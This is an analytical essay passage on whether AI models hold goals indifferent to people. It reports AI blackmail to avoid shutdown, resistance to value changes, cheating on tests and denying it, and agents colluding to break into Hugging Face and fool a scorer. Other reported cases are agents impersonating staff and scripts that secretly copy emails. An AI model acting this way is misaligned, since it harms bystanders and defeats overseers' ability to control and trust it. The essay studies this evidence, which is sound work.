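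Someone who prefers a parrot to a cat and a cat to a dog should also prefer a parrot to a dog. If they prefer the dog to the parrot, their preferences are circular. A model that answered at random would give circular preferences for a quarter of all such sets of three options. Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam did so less often, and the largest did so less than 1% of the time.

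The researchers then tried to summarise each model's answers with a score for every outcome. Each outcome *x* has an average score μ<sub>x</sub> and a spread σ<sub>x</sub>, which allows for some wavering. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. If the average scores differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

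Larger models also came closer to the idealised agents in the mathematical proofs. They valued a gamble at roughly the average value of its possible results. In 20 invented situations, they tended to rate a starting point by how likely it was to lead to an ending they liked, the kind of reasoning that instrumental goals require. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own top-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

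Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The models' answers are consistent, but they would also be consistent if each model were predicting how one thoughtful character would answer. The researchers could read the scores off the models' internal activity, but a model would need to store something like those scores to play the character well. Different large models also gave increasingly similar answers, which the researchers suspect is because the models learned from the same text.

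A model can also have consistent preferences without having a single goal, just as a person can have consistent preferences about pets, paintings and tax policy without pursuing any one of them above all else. So even if the models do have values in a full sense, the result supports the premise that capable systems weigh outcomes consistently, but it is little evidence of whether they would settle on one simple aim.

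### Systematic errors and random ones

Another way to look for a hidden goal is to study how a model fails. If it were pursuing something other than its task, its failures should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least 30 times each and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

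Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error but no bias, because its answers average 10. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, so only the first behaves like something with a steady wrong aim.

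The tasks included science questions, bugs in real software, and questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be partly because harder questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

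The results for model size were mixed. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to stay on the path towards it.

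Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on an online forum, objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. Incoherence here is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a smaller model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger model has 1 of each. The total error falls from 10 to 2, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. A superintelligence could therefore score as highly incoherent even if it almost never failed, and a program that always gave the same wrong answer would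 score as perfectly coherent. The critique adds that in most of the experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones.

A reply on behalf of the study accepted some of these criticisms, including that parts of the write-up overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the researchers had measured.

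The finding about long tasks seems to hold up despite the criticism, and the researchers call it their most robust. It is some evidence that models from the summer of 2025 were not secretly pursuing a goal of their own, since their errors would then presumably have been more consistent. But companies are working hard to make newer models keep to long tasks. The study also measures errors only where there is a known right answer, so it can't detect an agent that does its assigned work well while waiting for a chance to do something else.

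It also doesn't rule out a system that pursues the wrong goal because its developers rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers intended. Greater capability should shrink the first gap, but the researchers worry that the second would come to dominate where developers specify the reward badly.

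### Are cleverer things less consistent?

The 2026 study grew out of an essay by one of its authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who noticed that arguments about misaligned superintelligence assume it would be "supercoherent", meaning it would pursue a fixed goal more consistently than any human or institution does. Humans seem to be the smartest animals, yet they change their minds and sabotage their own plans.

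To test the assumption, he recruited 14 people who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most often, both. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Four drew up lists totalling 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal would explain their behaviour. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

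Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. They may also have rated clever creatures as incoherent because those creatures' aims are harder to recognize. For example, a crow could be as single-minded as a sea anemone but have plans that people don't understand.

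Even if the pattern is real, it may not be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein points out that an agent's effectiveness depends roughly on its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. In an invented example, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effectiveness of 30. One reader of the critique made a similar point with animals. A nematode worm may well be more coherent than a human, but a young civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to the worm than next to humans.

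The raters also judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests this might be because evolution preserves extra intelligence only in animals that use it to survive and breed. If so, AI systems that evolved without human control might become more coherent than the ones companies train today.

Incoherence is evidence mainly against the danger from a superintelligence with a virus's values, which would have to follow the single aim of copying itself through very long plans. It is much weaker evidence against the danger from one with a cockroach's values, which could keep switching between hunger and fear and still have no concern for anyone it hurt.

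### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known experiments on whether models would harm people come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Palat's *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* describes one from 2025. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Claude read that the company was going to shut it down and that the executive responsible, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96% of the relevant cases.

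Other companies' models behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) reported that leading models normally refused harmful requests, but sometimes turned to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when they had no ethical way to achieve their goals. Anthropic emphasised that it had deliberately limited the models' options. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later paper on AI agents that conceal crimes, describes these models as defending their original goal and resisting replacement. It also notes that researchers could read the models' step-by-step reasoning.

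Much as Omohundro predicted of his chess robot, the models harmed someone as a means to an end, without being told to. But the experiment doesn't show whether they had no concern for the executive or too little to prevent the blackmail. To test for indifference, the researchers would have to offer a harmless plan that worked just as well as the blackmail, and they had removed such options. An agent that cared about people even slightly would always choose the harmless plan, while an indifferent one would have no preference.

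When Anthropic later looked for the cause, its researchers first suspected that the training that follows a model's initial learning from text had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. They came to believe that the model had learned the behaviour from the text itself, which includes many stories about evil AIs that want to survive. The later training hadn't made the behaviour worse, but hadn't removed it either, because it consisted mostly of conversations rather than tasks in which a model uses tools.

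In *Anthropic fixes its 'evil' AI problem, explains why Claude resorted to blackmail*, Gupta reports what reduced it:

- Anthropic trained Claude to give principled advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, and the blackmail rate fell to 3%.
- Documents based on Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut such misconduct by more than a factor of three.
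- Adding unrelated tools and instructions to simple safety training made the rate fall faster.

Showing Claude examples of good behaviour was not enough. Anthropic says that teaching it why the bad behaviour was wrong worked best, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test.

Outside researchers have repeated part of the work. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models to reason about ethical problems, used a blackmail scenario and one in which the model could leak confidential files to a competitor. Every model refused to leak the files. Some answers about blackmail ran out of space, but the reasoning in all of them was heading towards refusal.

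### Is the model only continuing a story?

Boudry explains blackmail by AI models in the same way as their apparent deception. Following the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, he argues that a language model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do. The Summit Bridge emails contain a threatened machine, a guilty secret and a deadline, so a reader familiar with thrillers could guess that blackmail comes next.

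Anthropic's explanation partly supports this objection. If stories about evil AIs taught Claude to blackmail, and stories about good ones helped to stop it, then Claude was at least partly following the plot of a story. Boudry argues that a deployed model has nothing at stake, and he also notes that it does nothing until someone gives it a task.

Krier and Boudry also doubt that there is a single agent that could have the motive. Boudry cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that an AI system may consist of dozens of models that each start up for one small job and then stop, with no lasting entity behind them. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replies that people inside AI companies speak of a model's motivations because this helps them predict what it will do. One of Boudry's readers adds that agents already pursue goals, though only for short periods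 that are getting longer.

The objection is a good reason not to infer that Claude Opus 4 had a lasting wish to survive. Such a wish should also appear in settings that don't resemble a thriller, and the blackmail tests alone can't show that it does. But if the email account is real, a model that is only playing a villain still sends a real threat to the person it blackmails. Boudry grants that even the appearance of deception can be worrying when a system copies the behaviour of deceitful people. Over a single task, it may make no practical difference whether an agent wants to harm someone or is only continuing a story in which it harms them.

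The difference between an AI playing a role and one that has the goal of copying itself might matter more over years. A role can end when the setting changes, but an AI with that goal would look for opportunities in every setting. A superintelligence that was only playing a role could still do enormous damage before the role ended.

The objection hardly applies to the study of errors, because science questions and software faults don't cast the model as a villain. It may apply to part of the preference study. The questions about parrots and paintings don't resemble stories about rogue AIs, so the objection doesn't undermine the study's finding of consistency. But a few questions concern AIs' own power and survival, and science fiction may have influenced the answers to those.

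### What if the model recognises the test?

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. If it expects researchers to read its answer, it may avoid blackmail that it would otherwise attempt.

This problem particularly affects repeats of well-known experiments. The blackmail scenarios have been public since 2025, so newer models may have learned from text that describes them and explains what the researchers were looking for. Their refusals to blackmail are encouraging for those scenarios but weak evidence of how they would act in a new one. *Narration-of-Thought* therefore calls for harder and less public scenarios.

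Anthropic's results are slightly stronger evidence, because some of the material that reduced the blackmail had nothing to do with the test. Memorising the right answer to the Summit Bridge case wouldn't explain that material's effect. Even so, Anthropic cautions that its checks on models can't yet rule out every kind of dangerous independent action.

Recognizing that a scenario is staged could also make a model look worse than it is. If the model takes the emails for fiction, it may treat the blackmail as harmless play. So a high rate of misconduct in an implausible story is hard to interpret, and so is a low rate in a famous one.

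Some tests are less exposed to this problem. The study of errors gave models obvious exam questions, but recognizing them as such would not explain why long answers varied so much. Mazeika and colleagues asked about so many pairs that a model could hardly disguise the overall pattern. They note that GPT-4o may deny valuing people from some countries above others when asked directly, but its choices imply that it does.

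It is easier to coach a model's answers to direct questions about its own survival. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay that opposes the way companies retire old models, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models express much more aversion to their own retirement than newer ones do. The newer models may mind less, or they may have learned to express themselves differently. Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. We can't tell which explanation is right from what the models say.

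### Cheating at the task

Even without a threat or a story, a model can behave badly because cheating is the easiest way to get a good score. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of five leading models on computer security tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

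Both objections are weaker against this result than against the blackmail result. Security tasks don't need a rogue-AI plot, and a model that knew researchers were watching would have had a reason not to cheat. But the model may have assumed that breaking the rules of an exercise hurts nobody, so the result is weaker evidence that it would cheat a real person.

Cheating is the kind of failure that Hägele and colleagues fear will remain as models improve, because it can come from a badly chosen reward rather than a lack of skill. If training rewards a model whenever a test reports success, the model may learn to produce that report by any means that works. It would then have a narrow goal that leaves out the people who wanted the task done properly. The robot that takes supplies from whatever its goal omits has the same fault. But a model can cheat on a task and still refuse to hurt someone,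 so a habit of cheating doesn't show that it is indifferent to people in general.

### Virus, cockroach or neither?

The preference study by Mazeika and colleagues includes the closest test for a virus's values. They included outcomes in which an AI replicates, with descendants that resemble it to varying degrees. They gave each outcome a "fitness" score, the degree of resemblance multiplied by the reproductive benefit, and measured how closely a model's preferences followed these scores. The correlation was moderate for most models and above 0.5 for some.

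The copier would score close to 1, because it ranks outcomes only by copies. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in a model's preferences. It may not reflect a wish for copies at all, since a model that valued honesty might like the idea of more AIs that shared its values. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

The models' values also seem to have the wrong shape for a copier. When the researchers asked about different numbers of lives, or amounts of well-being, the answers often fitted the curve

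*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much value as going from a million to two million. The copier would value the second increase 100,000 times as much as the first. The curves describe lives and well-being, though, and a model might value copies of itself differently.

Present models don't seem indifferent to people, either. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These preferences are disturbing, but they give people some weight. Larger models also tended strongly to reject outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, although a few capable ones didn't. None of this guarantees safety, because an agent that puts itself first can still do great harm when its interests conflict with people's.

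The cockroach looks like a better match in its drive for safety. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when a company threatened to shut it down. Larger models in the preference study were also less willing to have their values changed, though the researchers say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

The models protected themselves much less consistently than a cockroach, which avoids heat and predators wherever it meets them. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers almost every time. They chose this example because it was among the most variable, so it isn't typical. Even so, it would be strange behaviour in a creature with a strong drive to survive.

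On this evidence, the tested models do not closely resemble a cockroach or a virus. Their preferences are more varied than a virus's, easier to change than a cockroach's, and usually include some concern for people. Further training changed these preferences considerably. It stopped the blackmail seen in Anthropic's test, and Mazeika and colleagues reduced a model's political bias by training its preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. This fits Heylighen's view that values acquired from text are less persistent than an animal's. However, a developer who rewarded the wrong things, or who didn't care, might also train away the concern for people.

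## What AI agents did in 2026, and whether alignment keeps up with capability

Anthropic's blackmail experiments used a fictional company and executive. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Developers use Hugging Face to store and share AI models and data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

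OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses for customers, to find out the most its models could do. It intended the agents to work alone, without access to the internet.

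METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions clearly allowed an agent to use only the flaw it had been given.

Some tasks turned out to be impossible because nobody could reach the flag through the flaw in question. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

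On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some became coordinators who assigned tasks. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and accessed some internal data and passwords. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then, agents had also gained full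 control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

### What the agents were after

Most of these agents already had their flags. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out a shortcut that produced the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

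METR thinks this was the main motive for the attack, ahead of stealing answers. It had an AI model label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, including about 60 for which this was the main motive. It labeled about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, and METR accepts that the two motives were often hard to separate.

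The check that the agents expected did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

### A narrow goal and a bystander

The attack looks a lot like what Omohundro predicted of his chess robot. The agents' task gave them no reason to want to hurt Hugging Face, but the company had something they thought would help. Sixty-six of the 100 agents were also interested in gaining access or passwords more generally, sometimes without knowing what they would use them for. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

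These agents could act on real computers, and they looked outside their task for a way to succeed. Critics of Omohundro had argued that a program would never look for a way to win outside its game, which may be true of chess programs. The agents were also highly capable, unlike the systems in earlier examples of training gone wrong, which Thorstad had described as very simple and more likely to misunderstand us. Misunderstanding doesn't explain what these agents did, because many of them wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One carried on with the reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

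Some of the agents did show some concern for outsiders. One found that it could send emails from a hijacked computer, and asked the group whether it could politely request access from the owner of a dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. An agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines held back on ethical grounds, though it went on using stolen passwords. A few agents read the message board and refused to take part.

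An agent that gave outsiders no weight would have had little reason for such scruples unless it worried about being caught, and METR found very little reasoning about hiding from humans. So the agents seem to have given Hugging Face some weight, but usually not enough to change what they did. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined the attack. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

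The agents' motives don't resemble those of a virus or a cockroach. METR's list includes no wish to multiply or to stay switched on, and agents often risked ending their own runs to get information for the others. One coordinator told an agent to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and the agent agreed because it believed it had already spoiled its chances of passing. Another agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead out of fairness to the group.

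Under Hamilton's rule, we would expect identical copies to treat each other this way, and about 95% of the agents ran on the same model. But the agents had not evolved to help their copies. OpenAI trains its models to work together on some tasks, and it believes this habit spread to situations where it had not allowed them to communicate. The agents were generous to each other but did much less for the company they were attacking.

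### What one case cannot show

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and METR studied the ones that had used the message board, so we can't infer from the attack how a typical agent behaves. The 700 attackers also can't be counted as independent evidence, because they read each other's messages and often followed each other's lead. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

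We infer the agents' motives from the reasoning they wrote down, which may not be what caused their actions. There was too much of it for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to go through about 1,300 very long records. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had been misleading.

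METR also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations of such incidents to cover both questions, which could take weeks or months. The second question matters a great deal for the case about superintelligence, because agents that will copy a company's private code to pass a test might still refuse to injure anyone. The incident did not test whether they would.

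### Did the scoring teach them to cheat?

The agents' behaviour may have come more from how developers reward models than from any lasting aim. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors examined how OpenAI scored the July test. An agent that admitted it couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark as one caught cheating.

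Suppose that a pass is worth 1 and a fail is worth 0, and that a cheat has a 10% chance of getting away with it. Cheating is then worth 0.1 on average, while honesty is worth nothing. If being caught cost *c* points, cheating would be worth

0.1 − 0.9*c*

so a penalty of just over 0.11 would be enough to make honesty the better choice. With a cheat that works half the time, the penalty would have to be more than 1.

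This can only be part of the explanation, because a model doesn't learn from its score on a test. But OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, handed in a copy and received a high reward. During one of the training runs that led to the research model, attempts to probe computer systems beyond the task became more common, as did the more serious kinds of forbidden communication between agents.

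Financiarul also describes an Anthropic experiment that supports this explanation. The company repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes in its tasks. Afterwards, the model was more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in a security exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers.

If this explanation is right, rewarding an AI for results while overlooking how it got them can lead it to harm bystanders, even if nobody gave it a bad goal. The explanation also suggests changing what training rewards, and OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

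### Other incidents

The July attack developed over several weeks. An agent had left a note for others as early as 12 May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. For example, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised there was no need to stop it.

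In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting system. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, OpenAI disclosed another four, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these "critical" but hadn't discovered them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

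Other companies' models have also caused trouble. In October a research company called Trajectory Labs told agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. The company says it never asked them to break into anything, but it repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the episode, describes how about 40 agents searched for weaknesses in the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the mathematics test, and pretended to be its employees. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up.

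Trajectory Labs says that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch could not confirm this. If so, this kind of behavior is not limited to the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Both cases began when agents kept trying to complete an impossible task. But the agents in the Epoch case were told never to give up, which comes close to telling them to go too far, so that case is weaker evidence of what agents do under ordinary instructions.

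It is hard to say how common such behaviour is, because the published totals count different things:

- At least 80 cases in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits, according to a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November. volny.centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that OpenAI rejects the allegations as presented.
- More than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories escaped their test environments and attacked outside organisations, according to Financiarul.
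- Tens of thousands of security incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating in September, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

None of these totals comes with a count of the tasks that agents completed without trouble, so we can't calculate a rate. The totals may also have grown because companies started looking harder for problems. And people can blame AI for failures it didn't cause. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence had caused a series of computer failures in November. Investigators instead found causes such as a router installation and an ordinary software bug.

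### Capability and alignment have no common scale

There is no common scale for comparing AI capability with alignment, although many people conclude from this record that capability is outrunning alignment. Researchers usually measure capability by how many tasks a model can do, or how hard those tasks are, and alignment by how often a model misbehaves in situations they have chosen. Nobody knows how many more mathematics problems a model would have to solve to match a given fall in its rate of blackmail.

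How large an improvement looks depends on how we describe it. If a model's rate of misconduct falls from 1% to 0.1%, it misbehaves a tenth as often, but its score for good behaviour rises by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%.

We can compare them indirectly by asking how much harm we should expect:

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of failure per task × average harm per failure

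Suppose an older model does a million tasks a day, fails badly once in every 1,000, and causes £10 of damage each time. The expected damage is £10,000 a day. A newer model does the same number of tasks and fails only once in every 10,000, but it has access to bank accounts and can break into other computers, so each failure causes £10,000 of damage. Its expected damage is £1 million a day. The newer model fails a tenth as often but is expected to cause 100 times as much damage, so its developer could truthfully report both better alignment and higher risk.

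Alignment keeps up in this sense only if the failure rate falls fast enough to offset growth in the number of tasks and the harm each failure does. If each year companies give agents twice as many tasks and each failure does three times as much harm, the failure rate must fall to a sixth of the previous year's level to keep the risk the same.

### Did alignment keep up in 2026?

As AI agents have become more capable, an old fault can do much more harm each time it occurs. OpenAI compares its agents to a boat-racing program that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. That program could only spoil a game, but agents with a similar fault can now break into a company.

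Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects the harm to keep growing. In a September warning quoted by IBTimes UK, he said a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one person's forecast, and it assumes the faults will remain.

Oversight is also getting harder. Financiarul describes companies that run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to monitor them, so people may see scores rise without noticing the bad behavior behind them.

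Further training, however, stopped the blackmail in Anthropic's test. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its research agents' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also believes its monitoring of models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if OpenAI had switched it on for these tests.

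These last two findings come from the company responsible for the incident, which already knew what to look for when it obtained them. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are many agents. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would still have taken part. Those seven would have had much less help, but in the incident a single agent found working passwords and passed them on to the rest.

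Better instructions and monitoring limit what a model does but may leave its goals unchanged. It is encouraging that these models respond so strongly to instructions, because a superintelligence that wanted only copies of itself would follow instructions only as long as that served its goal.

Attempts to improve alignment can also have side effects. On 18 November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, instructions an attacker hides in text the model will read.

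In late September, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety problems. This decision can support either view. OpenAI had built a model it was not prepared to release, which suggests that capability was ahead of alignment. But it recognised the problems before release, so its checks worked at least that far.

OpenAI's precautions clearly fell behind its agents' abilities in the summer of 2026. It is much less clear that models' values are getting worse, because no one has measured them in the same way over time across a representative range of situations.

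A single failure by a superintelligence might do so much harm that even a one-in-a-million chance of it would be too high. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the situations in which the superintelligence could do the most damage, and testers could only simulate those because real tests would be too dangerous.

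## What AI researchers think of the argument

AI researchers know better than most people how training shapes what a system does, so their views on the argument about indifferent goals are worth knowing. But those views can't show whether the argument is sound, because parts of it belong to philosophy and biology, in which most AI researchers have no special training, and a popular argument can still contain a mistake. Many surveys also cover only when powerful AI will arrive or how likely it is to end in disaster, and people can answer both questions without having considered the argument.

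### Russell's argument

The research project AI Impacts has run four large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it asked about the argument itself, using an excerpt from an essay by Stuart Russell. The excerpt combined his remark about neglected variables with the claim that a capable system will protect itself and gather resources to succeed at its task. In Russell's summary, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". His description fits the copier, whose goal leaves out everything except copies, though he wasn't writing about viruses.

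For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The survey summarised Russell's argument and then asked three questions:

1. Has Russell identified an important problem?
2. Is working on it now more or less valuable than working on other problems in AI?
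3. Is it harder or easier than those other problems?

Among respondents, 41% called the problem the argument describes very important, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. It was rated harder than other problems by 36% and much harder by 21%, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

A researcher could consistently give all three answers, for example if they think the problem concerns machines that nobody will build for decades. "Important" is also ambiguous. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, says it is crazy not to rank the problem among the field's most important. It also includes a maxim that a problem's importance depends on having a reasonable way to attack it, not on its consequences. A researcher who used the word that way might expect misaligned AI to be a catastrophe and still give the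 problem a lower rating.

Researchers can also agree with Russell without expecting an AI that seeks power. Respondents to the same survey rated how likely it was that at least some leading systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Among those asked about people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% thought these concerns came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

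### The edition published in 2026

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth edition of AI Impacts' survey, which was published in September 2026 but collected its answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

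Portfolio gives no figures for Russell's argument. Its closest result is that 46% of respondents thought a powerful AI with wrongly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 83% for AI making it easier to spread false information. As Grace and colleagues noted about the same kind of question in 2023, people may rate a scenario as concerning because they think it would be disastrous, likely, or both. So the 46% doesn't measure how many accept the argument. A researcher might accept every step but feel little concern because she expects developers to set the goals properly.

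The survey's most quoted figure is respondents' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when hardly anyone has changed their mind. If 51 people out of 100 say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if two people switch from 5% to 10%. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

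People often misquote the figure as well. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But the question also covers futures in which people survive and permanently lose power. A superintelligence with a cockroach's values that ruled people for good but let them live could therefore count towards the 10%.

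### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment in three ways, and each respondent saw only one of them.

| What the question asked about | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

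These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to catastrophe and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the people who were asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities, as in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

Wording can matter far more than this when people estimate small risks. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers may be somewhat less affected by wording because they are more used to probabilities.

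The questions about Russell's argument may also be biased, because respondents read a well-known computer scientist's case for worrying and judged it without first reading a critic's reply. Reading Thorstad's distinction between a useful goal and a catastrophic one, for instance, might have changed some answers.

### Who replies

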